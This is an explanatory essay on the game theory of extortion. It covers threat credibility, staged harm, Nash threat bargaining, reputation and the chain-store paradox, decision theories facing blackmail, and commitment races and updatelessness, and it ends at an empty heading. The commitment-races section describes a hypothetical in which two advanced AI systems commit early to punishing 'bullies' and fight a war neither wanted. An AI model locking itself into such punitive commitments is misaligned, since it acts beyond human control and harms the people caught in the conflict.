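If the threatener would benefit from carrying out the threat, the result depends on how long the relationship lasts. In the earlier example, the photographer can sell a compromising picture to a magazine for $20,000, and here we assume the actress would pay up to $25,000 to stop him. If he can't commit himself, one large payment won't protect her, because he can take her money and then sell the picture anyway. Monthly payments don't help if both of them know which month is the last. In that month he will sell whatever she has paid,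 so she pays nothing. He then gains nothing by waiting in the month before, so she pays nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so he sells the picture at once.

If there is no last month, she can keep him from selling the picture by paying him every month. In the University of Helsinki slides, the payments that would do this range from roughly $200 to $250 a month if a dollar next month is worth 1% less to both of them than a dollar today. At the bottom of the range, he earns about 1% a month on a picture he could sell for $20,000, so he has no reason to sell it. At the top, she would be no worse off if he sold it. She keeps paying because she expects him to sell as soon as she stops. In another equilibrium, she pays nothing and he sells immediately.

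Schelling would call the photographer's statement a warning, and it also fails Armstrong's test for extortion, because the photographer profits from the sale. So in this model, the only threats that earn money are ones that neither Schelling nor Armstrong would call extortion.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, apply similar reasoning to states. They note that some medieval cities bought peace with annual payments to stronger neighbours. Regular tribute can keep the peace if both states prefer it to war and the weaker state believes that cutting the payments would lead to war. The arrangement may break down if the parties are risk-averse and each payment strengthens the aggressor, because the weaker state then faces growing demands from a worse position. Schwarz and Sonin think this helps explain why rulers such as Louis XVI refused to compromise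 before revolutions.

### Doing the harm in stages

Schwarz and Sonin's main result concerns threats that would hurt both sides if carried out. They confirm that a threatener can extract nothing with a single, indivisible threat of this kind, but find that one who can divide the threat into small parts may be able to extract everything the victim would pay to avoid the harm.

A variation on Alice's button shows how this could work. Suppose Bob earns $100 a day, and Alice can press a button that destroys one day of his earnings but costs her $5. She demands $20 a day. If Bob refuses, she presses the button that evening, and he goes back to paying the next day. If she ever fails to press it after a refusal, he concludes that she never will and stops paying for good. It therefore makes sense for Alice to spend $5 on pressing the button, since this preserves her income of $20 a day. Bob is better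 off paying, because refusing would save him $20 but lose him $100.

This works only if there is always another day. On a known last day, Alice would have no future income to protect and wouldn't press, so the scheme would fail that day and, by the same reasoning, on every day before it, as with the monthly payments. This fits Schwarz and Sonin's finding that a blackmailer who can do the harm only a fixed number of times gets nothing. Even with no last day, there is another equilibrium in which Bob never pays and Alice never presses.

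A threatener can also divide a catastrophe into small risks. Alice's original button costs her $500, so an action with a 1% chance of setting it off costs her $5 on average. Schwarz and Sonin call this brinkmanship and compare it to shooting over somebody's head. (Armstrong uses the same word for threatening to wreck a deal.) They think it applies to ordinary management too. If a manager can only fire a worker or keep him, he only has to do enough work to make her indifferent between the two. If she can also impose small penalties, she can get more work out of him, perhaps without ever imposing one.

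Lawsuits show that stages can work even when the dispute has a definite end. Bebchuk (1996), in *On Divisibility and Credibility*, considers plaintiffs whose legal costs exceed their expected winnings, and argues that dividing the costs over time may help such a plaintiff and can never hurt. Suppose a plaintiff expects to win $70,000 and each side would spend $100,000 on the case. If she had to spend it all at once, she wouldn't sue, and the defendant could ignore her. Now suppose each side spends $50,000 on preparation and then $50,000 on the trial.

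1. Once the preparation is over, the trial costs her another $50,000 and wins her $70,000, so she would go ahead. It would cost the defendant $120,000.
2. Both gain by settling for something between $20,000 and $120,000. If they split the difference, he pays $70,000.
3. At the beginning, she can foresee that spending $50,000 on preparation will bring her $70,000. Her threat to start the case is therefore credible, and the defendant has reason to settle before either of them spends anything.

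The plaintiff's last stage is worth completing because she has already paid for the earlier ones, whereas Alice's last press is never worth making. Elhauge finds a similar pattern in contract disputes, where one party usually withholds performance a day at a time. A builder who stays away from the shop for a day loses little, and she expects the shopkeeper to give in before her losses add up.

### If the victim can get the money back

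A court could try to make extortion unprofitable by ordering Alice to return whatever Bob pays her. But if she has promised her accomplice $600 and knows that Bob can reclaim his $1,000, his payment is worthless to her, so she presses the button and he loses $10,000 instead of $1,000.

This is why Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, object to undoing payments made under a credible threat, but they allow two exceptions. A rule that undoes payments helps Bob if the threat was never credible, since he gets his money back and Alice won't carry out the threat anyway. It also helps if it deters people from making threats. If Alice had known about the rule early enough, she wouldn't have promised her accomplice anything, so the same rule could ruin a Bob who has already been threatened while protecting a later Bob from being threatened at all. This conflict between rescuing a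 present victim and discouraging future threats is also central to the case for refusing extortion as a policy.

### Three ratios

A credible threat can still be unprofitable. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, proposes three ratios for judging when extortion is attractive. He writes *a* for the outcome if the target gives in, *b* if nothing happens, and *c* if the threatener carries out the threat. Subscript 1 marks the threatener's payoff and subscript 2 the target's.

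| Ratio | Formula | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's possible gain to her possible loss | r₁ = (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) | 1,000 / 500 = 2 |
| Target's cost of paying to his further loss if punished | r₂ = (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) | 1,000 / 9,000 = 1/9 |
| Harm to the target to cost to the threatener | t = (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) | 10,000 / 500 = 20 |

As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1. Alice's threat easily meets all three conditions.

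The second ratio is Ellsberg's critical risk expressed as odds, since a 10% chance is odds of one to nine. The first ratio gives a matching threshold for Alice. If she has bound herself to press after a refusal, she gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so the threat is profitable on average if the chance that he pays is above one in three. The next table shows how both thresholds change with her demand.

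| Demand | r₁ | r₂ | Bob should pay if the chance of her pressing is above | A committed Alice profits if the chance of his paying is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 98% |
| $1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 10% | 33% |
| $5,000 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 9% |
| $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 90% | 5% |

If she demanded $10, Bob might well pay, but she would be risking $500 to get it. Paying $9,000 would be almost as bad for him as the punishment. By Baumann's rule of thumb, the promising demands are between $500 and $5,000.

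The third ratio, t, is 20 in every row. It adds to the rule only when the concession is worth more to one party than to the other. When the target hands over money that both parties value equally, t equals r₁ divided by the critical risk (here 2 divided by 0.1), so it must be above 2 if the first two conditions hold. t is also harder to interpret than the other two ratios, because it compares one person's loss with another's. The losses here can be compared in dollars, but two people's utilities have no common unit.

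The three ratios don't tell us whether Alice would carry out her threat if her demand were refused. Backward induction implies that she would back down even when all three favour her. Baumann leaves open how credibility fits into his framework.

He also considers the case where Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and costs him $11,000 (which puts him in debt). The first ratio falls from 2 to 0.4 and the third from 20 to 4.4. If Alice is committed to carrying out her threat, it is now profitable only if Bob is more than 71% likely to pay, up from 33%. The second ratio moves slightly in her favour, from 1/9 to 1/10, because Bob now has more to lose by refusing, so his button protects him only by making her less willing to threaten him.

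Bob's counterthreat must be credible too, which is its obvious weakness. By the time he had to carry it out, he would have lost everything and would be going into debt to punish her. Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to a counterthreat because it is retaliation, and the model of anger supports this view. A target can also announce that he will punish the threat itself, even if the threatener never carries it out. Baumann treats the criminal law against extortion as a measure of this kind, which lowers r₁ for anyone tempted to try it.

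### Nash's solution rewards the capacity to harm

If both Alice and Bob could bind themselves, how much should she ask for? In 1953 John Nash extended his theory of bargaining to cases in which the players choose what they will do to each other if they fail to agree. Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Pay for intersection priority*, a paper on traffic control, set out the version for players who can pay each other money. They first find the largest total that the players could share. Each player then gets

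½ × (total + own payoff if the threats go ahead − other player's payoff if the threats go ahead)

Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them if nobody presses a button. If Alice threatens to press the button, failing to agree would leave her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. Her share under an agreement is therefore (20,000 + 9,500 − 0) / 2, or $14,750. Bob keeps $5,250, so he pays her $4,750, nearly five times her original demand.

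If she threatened to do nothing, the last two terms would cancel and each would keep $10,000. Her threat shifts the division because carrying it out would hurt Bob more than her. Her share rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of harm to Bob and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of cost to herself. So a threat improves her share exactly when t is above 1. This gives Baumann's third condition a clearer purpose than it has in his own framework. If pressing the button cost her nothing, she would get $15,000, and if it cost her $10,000, she would get only what she started with.

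Bob's button helps him much less here. If he threatens to use it, the payoffs without an agreement become $7,500 for Alice and −$1,000 for Bob, and her share falls only to $14,250. In Baumann's framework, the counterthreat makes Alice far more reluctant to take the risk. Nash's solution involves no such risk, because the players foresee each other's threats and always agree.

Nash's solution doesn't treat the $10,000 that Bob owned before the threat as a default he is entitled to keep. The result isn't advice to pay, because Nash reaches $4,750 by assuming that both players are bound to their threats. Bob should pay that amount only if he thinks the chance that Alice will press is above 47.5%. If Alice can't bind herself, she is again threatening something she wouldn't want to do.

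### Who is watching

Alice may not need a forfeit if other people will hear what she did to Bob. Armstrong's argument about audiences begins with someone who has twenty targets. She may want one of them to resist, because punishing him shows the other nineteen that she is serious. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty Bobs, and ruining the first costs her $500. If this persuades the others to pay, she collects $19,000. It is worth doing even if it persuades only one of them.

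This means that being known to refuse gives a target less protection. If he and Alice were alone, she would gain nothing by punishing someone who was never going to pay. With nineteen others watching, she may punish him anyway. The photographer with a file of compromising pictures is in the same position as Alice, since publishing one frightens the other people in the file. If he has several pictures of a single victim, he can make another threat in stages by publishing one and keeping the rest.

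Backward induction limits this argument too. If everybody knows that the twentieth Bob is the last, Alice won't press the button when he refuses, because no later target will be there to learn from it. The nineteenth Bob can then also expect her not to press it, and so on back to the first. Her reputation is worth protecting only if there is no known last target, or if the targets suspect that she might enjoy pressing the button.

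Targets can also make extortion less profitable by acting together. Baumann asks whether it would be easier for Alice to extort ten people with $1,000 each than one Bob with $10,000. She can threaten them one at a time if they don't cooperate. But if all ten would retaliate on behalf of any one of them, she has less to gain from each threat than from threatening Bob, and just as much to lose.

The incentives reverse if one target faces many possible extorters. Armstrong's example is a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Paying one group encourages the others, so refusing can be worthwhile even if the consequences are severe. The extorters have no other targets to impress by carrying out a threat. In the extreme case, twenty people each with a button like Alice's might demand $1,000 from Bob, who has only $10,000. He can't pay them all, so paying the first few would do little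 to protect him. Baumann tentatively concludes that competing threats against one person don't work very well, because they make a general policy of refusal more attractive.

Armstrong finds the other combinations harder to predict. With many extorters and many targets, each side has a reputation to protect, and an extorter may attack or hold back for reasons unrelated to her current target. With one extorter and one target, as in the Cold War, there is no outside audience, and the result depends on the individuals.

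According to Armstrong, a reputation for wrecking deals works differently from a reputation for extortion. Suppose someone looking for a business partner walks out whenever she doesn't get the larger share. If she walks out on one of twenty possible partners, the other nineteen offer her fewer and worse deals, because they would rather work with someone else. This makes it easier to hold out for a fair share against her than to resist an extorter. But if people disagree about what is fair, she can make some excessive demands, as long as the other possible partners don't find them excessive.

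Dominant buyers such as Walmart seem to be an exception to the expectation that extortionate threats drive partners away. Their reputation for dropping expensive suppliers lowers the prices they pay. The reader who raised this case thought the tactic had worked well for Walmart some decades ago and for Hollywood more recently.

Armstrong's answer that this is closer to extortion fits his original conditions, which assume that nobody can force anyone into a deal and that everyone gains about equally from a fair deal. A supplier who needs Walmart much more than Walmart needs him doesn't meet the second condition. But if every walk-away threat that benefits from a tough reputation counts as extortion, the claim that such a reputation isn't profitable becomes true by definition. It seems better to say that the result depends on whether the people watching can take their business elsewhere. A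 shopkeeper paying for protection can't easily move out of the gang's reach, and a supplier with one customer is in a similar position, although Walmart, unlike the gang, can legally carry out its threat.

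## The argument for refusing extortion and its main objections

Once Alice has made her demand, Bob can use his critical risk to decide whether to pay. The case for refusal depends on whether she would have made the demand if she had expected him to refuse. The argument has three premises.

1. Extorters make a threat only when they think the target is likely enough to pay.
2. Their expectations follow the target's policy, so they threaten a known refuser less often than a known payer.
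3. The threats a refuser avoids would have cost him more than the punishments he suffers from the threats he still receives.
4. So a target should adopt a policy of refusing extortion.

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a richer Bob would receive a hundred demands for $1,000 over his life if he always paid, which would cost him $100,000. If he always refuses, and each refusal costs him $10,000, he comes out ahead only if he receives fewer than ten demands. His policy has to deter more than 90% of the threats. If extorters carry out only half their threats, he can afford up to twenty. In general, refusal is the cheaper policy when

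threats received as a refuser ÷ threats received as a payer < critical risk ÷ chance of punishment after a refusal

This makes the argument much weaker for someone who could be killed over the contents of his wallet, because refusing would be worthwhile only if it deterred almost all potential robbers.

The first premise holds when Alice has bound herself to press the button, because she then profits only if Bob is more than one-third likely to pay. It doesn't hold for someone who would enjoy ruining Bob, or for a photographer with a real offer from a magazine. The argument therefore covers only threats that depend on the hope of payment.

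The second premise is more demanding because it requires the target to have a settled policy and the extorter to have some way of finding out what it is. A bank teller gains nothing from resolving to refuse if the woman with the glass of acid picks a window at random.

The conclusion is about which policy to adopt. Much of the philosophical dispute is about a separate question, whether Bob should stick to the policy once Alice has threatened him anyway.

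### The chain-store paradox

Extorters most often learn about a target's policy from what he did last time. Backward induction seems to rule out such learning whenever the number of encounters has a known limit. Reinhard Selten showed why in "The Chain Store Paradox" (1978), using a company with branches in twenty towns.

In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he stays out, the chain gets 5 and he gets 1. If he opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. The same backward induction applies as in Alice's case, where it led her not to punish the last of her twenty targets. In the last town, the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market there, and therefore in every earlier town. Its total is 40. If it fought the first two rivals and this deterred the other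 eighteen, its total would be 90.

Selten accepted the logic of the induction but found the aggressive strategy more convincing, and said he would fight if he were running the chain, so he called the result a paradox.

The chain threatens a price war to deter its rivals, but a policy of refusing extortion has the same structure. Bob corresponds to the chain, the extorters to the rivals, and refusing and suffering the punishment to the price war. If everyone knows that Bob would rather pay than be punished, and knows which extorter is last, Bob pays the last one and his earlier refusals achieve nothing.

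Two 1982 papers, "Reputation and Imperfect Information" by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and "Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence" by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved the problem by dropping the assumption that the rivals know exactly what the chain wants. Even a slight suspicion that the chain likes price wars can keep rivals out.

Kreps and Wilson's solution also works for extortion. Suppose a shopkeeper faces twenty extorters in turn. Each can demand $1,000 and is committed to doing $1,500 of damage if he refuses. An extorter loses $1,000 if he refuses, so she makes a threat only if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to pay. The extorters think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that he is stubborn and never pays, and that otherwise he cares only about money.

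1. An ordinary shopkeeper would pay the last extorter. She holds back only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to be stubborn.
2. The extorter before her has more to worry about, because an ordinary shopkeeper may refuse in order to look stubborn. In equilibrium he refuses just often enough that a refusal raises the last extorter's suspicion to one half. If the suspicion starts at one in four, the overall chance of a refusal is already 50%, which is enough to deter her.
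3. The suspicion needed to deter an extorter halves again for each further one still to come. With ten left, it is one in 1,024.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that he is stubborn is enough to make the first eleven extorters leave him alone, although he is almost certainly an ordinary man who would pay if he faced only one of them. If one of the first ten did threaten him, he would certainly refuse, even though refusing would cost him $500 more than paying, because paying would show every later extorter that he wasn't stubborn. If the eleventh threatened him, the chance that he would refuse would be only about 51%, which is just enough to deter her. With nine extorters left, that chance falls to about one in four, and they start to threaten him.

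In repeated play, then, the second premise can hold despite backward induction. Refusal is easier to sustain for the shopkeeper than for Bob, who loses an extra $9,000 by refusing and would have to avoid nine later demands to recover it. In the model, reputation protects whichever party has it, so it can help an extorter with many targets just as well.

### Mechanical blackmail

Reputation doesn't help a target who will only ever face one extorter, but his policy can still protect him if the extorter can predict what he will do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) study such a case in *Functional Decision Theory* and credit it to Soares and Fallenstein, whose earlier paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), used a blackmail problem to argue that other agents could exploit a standard theory of rational choice.

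A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1 million. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It stops only if the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She is afraid of incriminating herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay. Her predictions are perfect. When the program starts, it sends him a letter. Should he pay?

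The program removes any doubt that she would carry out the threat. The remaining disagreement is about what the target should imagine when he considers refusing.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up causal decision theory as choosing the action with the best causal effect. A target who follows this theory imagines changing his action and its effects while holding everything else fixed. The program is already running, and nothing he does now can affect the prediction that started it. He loses $1,000 by paying and $1 million by refusing, so he pays.

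Under evidential decision theory, he chooses the action that would be the best news. Once he has the letter, learning that he will refuse would be news of a $1 million loss, so he pays here too.

Functional decision theory treats the victim's choice as the output of a decision procedure, and the blackmailer had to work out that same output to predict him. When he imagines a different output, he also imagines changes in everything that depends on it, including her prediction. He refuses because if the output on seeing the letter is "pay", she starts the program and he loses $1,000, whereas if it is "refuse", she foresees this and never starts the program.

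| Theory | What the target calculates | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Average payoff, given the letter and given that he acts this way | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Causal | Average payoff, given the letter, if he acted this way and only the effects of his act changed | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Functional | Average payoff if his decision procedure had this output on seeing the letter | −$1,000 | $0 |

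Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of the other two theories would pay for the chance to commit to refusing before the blackmailer made her prediction. All three theories therefore accept the argument as advice about which policy to have, but they disagree about what to do once the letter has arrived.

The argument for refusing doesn't require the blackmailer to predict perfectly. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so functional decision theory still recommends refusing, even to a target who knows she has made a mistake about him. If she is wrong about 0.11% of them, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the theory recommends paying. (The paper prints 0.11% as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) The break-even point is 0.1%, which is again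 the target's critical risk.

A follower of functional decision theory refuses to pay blackmailers but still keeps some bargains after getting what he wanted. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If he follows causal or evidential decision theory, he will have no reason to pay once he is safely in the city. He knows this in advance, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and she leaves him there. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, so she rescues him. Christiano distinguished trade from extortion by whether being someone who pays makes you better off, as it does with the driver, or worse off, as it does with a blackmailer.

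Evidential decision theory has its own weakness here. Suppose a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor finds out whether she has them, then writes to her that he has sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be evidence that she has no termites. Under the other two theories she should refuse, because her payment can't affect the termites. The letter isn't really a threat, since its writer can't affect the termites either, but he can still use it to take money from people who choose actions for what they indicate rather than what they affect.

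Functional decision theory requires the target to imagine a mathematical function producing an output that it doesn't in fact produce, and nobody has a general method for working out what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares, who invented the theory, call this perhaps its largest open problem. They reply that people already manage in practice, since they can often tell when somebody is predicting them and what follows from that. This reply is plausible for the blackmailer's program, where the problem states exactly what depends on what, but less reassuring for a real extorter, whose prediction might rest on something as superficial as the target's haircut.

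### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, gives the objection that most people feel. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a case in which you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Functional decision theory says to refuse because she probably wouldn't have blackmailed someone who would refuse. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because she has already blackmailed you and you can no longer avoid that.

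This objection applies only to the claim that a good policy makes the refusal itself rational. It doesn't affect any of the three premises or the advice to adopt a policy of refusal while there is still time.

The example is a little unfair to functional decision theory. If exposure would cost you $1 million, the theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. At the 0.09% error rate, refusing would cost $900 on average to save $1, so the theory would recommend paying. But Schwarz can stipulate a more accurate blackmailer, and a few people who follow the theory will then lose $1 million because they refused to pay $1.

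*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* replies that the comparison is irrelevant because people who refuse don't receive the letter. With a perfect predictor, this is true by stipulation. Schwarz answers in the comments on his post that he meant a fallible blackmailer, so some refusers do receive letters.

If a million payers and a million refusers face the mechanical blackmailer, with her 0.09% error rate, every payer gets a letter and loses $1,000, for a total of $1 billion. Only 900 refusers get a letter, but each loses $1 million, for a total of $900 million. As a group, the refusers lose $100 million less, even though each of the 900 would have been $999,000 better off if he had paid.

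Schwarz accepts that selfish refusers can do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory. He would rather compare how people do when they face the same choice, however they came to face it, and by that test those who pay do better. He says he can't prove his test is the better one. A comment on the reply quotes the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, who suspects that agreeing on a measure of performance would be about as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. That seems right in this case, because the two sides disagree about whether to count from before the letter, which favours refusal, or from after it, which favours payment.

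Schwarz offers another way to get the benefits of refusal, which is for the target to have so much pride that he would rather both he and the blackmailer suffer than submit to her. Causal decision theory then recommends refusing, because that is what he prefers. If the blackmailer knows this about him, she leaves him alone. The reply is that this changes the problem instead of solving it, since the problem specifies what the target wants. That is a fair point about decision theory. But someone who hopes never to be blackmailed may not care whether pride or a theory protects him, and Dufwenberg and colleagues' model of anger suggests that pride, at least, is something people already have.

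### Parfit's threat-fulfiller and threat-ignorer

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit separates the question of which disposition to have from that of how to act. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out her threats even when this is disastrous for her too. She has a bomb that could destroy the island, and she makes the other person work for her by regularly threatening to explode it. She can demand anything that still leaves his life worth living.

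He can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who takes no notice of threats whatever the consequences. She will see that he has changed and will probably not make a new threat, because it would gain her nothing and might kill her. Parfit thinks it would be rational for the man to change himself in this way. But if she did make another threat, ignoring it would be irrational, because it would get both of them killed.

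Parfit therefore accepts the argument's conclusion and agrees with Schwarz about the act. In the island case, much also depends on who changes first. Becoming a threat-ignorer would have been suicide for the man if the woman had already threatened to explode the bomb in response.

### A threatener can ignore the target's policy

So far, the extorter has predicted what the target will do, or looked at his record, and left him alone if he wouldn't pay. But she could also adopt a policy that doesn't depend on his. The table shows Alice's and Bob's gains compared with the default, with Alice's first.

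| | Bob pays only threateners whom refusal wouldn't have deterred | Bob never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only people who would pay her | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice threatens everyone and always punishes a refusal | +1,000, −1,000 | −500, −10,000 |

If we hold Alice's policy fixed, the flexible Bob in the left column never does worse than the stubborn Bob in the right column. But Alice does best to threaten everyone if she can see that he is flexible, and to leave him alone if she can see that he is stubborn. Bob therefore has a reason to ignore her policy, and she has the same kind of reason to ignore his. The top right and bottom left are both equilibria, but if neither gives way, they end up in the bottom right.

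This symmetry objection applies to the first two premises and does not affect the arithmetic of the third. A stubborn Alice threatens Bob without expecting him in particular to pay, so no policy of his would have stopped her. She may have become stubborn because she expected people in general to give in to stubbornness, but Bob's policy can't change that once he has met her.

Facts outside the table might favour one side. For example, targets could agree to support each other, or an extorter might be better able to make her commitment known. The case for refusal then depends on those facts rather than on the logic of deterrence alone.

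### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever is stubborn first, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating and give in to credible threats themselves. In everyday life, concern for reputation usually restrains them, since even they won't give in if that would invite more bullying. He thinks reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

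Kokotajlo's model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it and still has his own. If both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo says an agent loses the race to commit first if it learns about the other's commitment, or works it out, before making its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, and agents may commit while they still know very little.

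In Kokotajlo's example of how this could go wrong, two advanced AI systems each commit early to punishing bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two rules often give different answers. Years later the systems meet, each makes a demand that it considers fair, and their commitments lock them into a war that both wanted to prevent. A policy of refusing extortion can cause the same trouble between people who disagree about the default, as with the union and the management.

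Kokotajlo isn't certain that any of this will be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent could resist the pressure just by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. He kept the more modest claim that his scheme might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster.

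### Updatelessness

Some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid these races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in, even if another action would now be better. Someone who refuses the mechanical blackmailer after receiving her letter is acting this way.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that this doesn't settle how two such agents would deal with each other. Yudkowsky objects in a comment that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but thinks the difficulty is deciding what the earlier self should want. If the agent lets its actions depend on what it learns about others, it can adapt to them, but they can exploit this. If it doesn't, it is safe from exploitation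 but may end up in conflict with an equally rigid agent. He thinks no rule can determine which is better without relying on the agent's prior beliefs.

Bob's best policy depends on his prior. Suppose he has to choose a policy before he meets anyone, and he believes that 5% of Alices are stubborn while the rest would leave a refuser alone. Refusing costs him $500 on average and paying costs him $1,000, so he commits to refusing. If he thinks 20% are stubborn, refusing costs $2,000 on average, so he commits to paying. Both versions of Bob are updateless, and both choose correctly given their beliefs. Alice likewise has to guess how many Bobs will pay. If each is wrong about the other, Bob can end up ruined and Alice poorer even though both reasoned perfectly.

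Anthony DiGiovanni also discusses this symmetry in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Threateners and targets both have an incentive to adopt strategies that don't depend on the other's, so threats won't necessarily stop just because targets benefit from being unresponsive.

A comment under Soto's post describes the regress in Chicken. If my opponent would swerve for a robot that never swerves, I want to turn myself into that robot. My opponent can reason the same way, so I shouldn't be someone who swerves for robots. But if I don't swerve for them, I am one myself, and if my opponent does the same, we crash.

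Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help. Soto accepts that superintelligent agents may solve many problems that look impossible to us, but he compares this one to beating a copy of yourself at Go. As the players get better, they find cleverer ways both to cooperate and to take a bit more than their share. He grants that cooperation might improve faster, but considers that an extra assumption that needs an argument.

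His objection leaves much of the case for refusal intact. A target still has good reason to refuse if he is confident that most extorters will look at his policy and that few are stubborn, but he can't derive that confidence from the definition of rationality.

### Stones and the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Forum writers often call a completely unresponsive threatener a stone or a rock. Even the firmest opponent of paying extorters would step aside for a rolling boulder, for the same reason that Bob would buy sandbags against the river. Extorters therefore gain by appearing equally unresponsive. For example, Alice can send an employee with no authority to negotiate, or wire the button to go off at noon and leave town.

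The natural reply is to ask where the boulder came from. If it rolled downhill by itself, stepping aside won't bring more boulders. If somebody pushed it because she expected people to step aside, she is the extorter, and giving way will encourage her to push more. This reply saves the second premise by applying it to the person who pushed the boulder. It works only if the target can tell pushed boulders from natural ones, and it assumes that the pusher pays attention to targets like him. If Alice has set up her machine for a town where nearly everyone pays, and accepts that a few people will refuse, then Bob's refusal, however firm, has almost no effect on what she does.

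The May 2025 post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma" – on nuking rocks* quotes an argument by Yudkowsky about a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100. The players can read each other's source code or have track records of doing what they say. One player could threaten to press Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect herself. But she would have no reason to threaten a rock that always defects, since a rock can't give in. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, and that it should be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides but should not build in any ability to respond to threats.

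The post replies that an extortionist might have a good reason to nuke a rock. If agents could escape him by turning themselves into rocks, they all would, so he nukes an occasional rock to keep his other victims convinced that surrender is their best option. He has then become a rock himself, one that always threatens, and the post questions whether a rational agent would really choose to die with him instead of giving in.

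Yudkowsky's argument makes an exception for agents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. The post describes such an agent and gives it a motive, so the case for refusing depends on how common these agents are. With the usual payoffs, a player who gives in, cooperating while the other defects, gets 0. Suppose refusing leads to mutual cooperation, worth 3, with an extorter who responds to refusal, and to −100 with one who doesn't. Refusing is then better on average only if fewer than about 3% of extorters don't respond to refusal. If those who do respond move only to mutual defection, worth 1, the limit is about 1%.

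These limits assume that the share of unresponsive extorters is fixed. But some extorters will have become unresponsive because they expected targets to make this calculation and give in, so the share depends partly on how often targets give in.

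## Responses between full refusal and full payment

Bob could pay some of the time, but rarely enough that Alice wouldn't expect to gain by threatening him.

### Paying too rarely to reward the threat

An Alice who is committed to pressing the button after a refusal profits only if Bob is more than one-third likely to pay. If he pays with probability *p*, the threat earns her an average of

1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*) = 1,500*p* − 500

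If Bob pays 33% of the time, which he could arrange by rolling a hundred-sided die, the extortionist loses $5 on average by threatening him, so she does better not to make the threat.

Bob loses nothing if the policy deters her. If she threatens him regardless and always carries out the threat, he loses 0.33 × 1,000 + 0.67 × 10,000, or $7,030 on average. That is less than the $10,000 he would lose by refusing outright, but about seven times the $1,000 he would lose by paying.

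The mixed policy depends on deterrence nearly as much as complete refusal does. If Bob would otherwise face a stream of such demands, the mixed policy serves him better than habitually paying only if it deters about six in seven of them, compared with nine in ten for complete refusal.

Bob also gives up most of his margin for error. If he pays 33% of the time and pressing the button costs Alice $450 instead of $500, she gains about $28 on average by threatening him. Paying 25% of the time would be safer. Alice would then lose $125 on average at the original cost, but Bob's average loss if she threatened him anyway would rise to $7,750.

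In general, the payment probability has to stay below

threatener's loss after a refusal ÷ (her gain from payment + her loss after a refusal)

The method is therefore cheapest against threats that would cost the threatener far more to carry out than she hopes to win. If pressing the button cost Alice $9,000, Bob could pay almost 90% of the time without making her threat profitable, and he would lose only about $1,900 on average if she threatened him anyway.

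### The ultimatum game and Chicken

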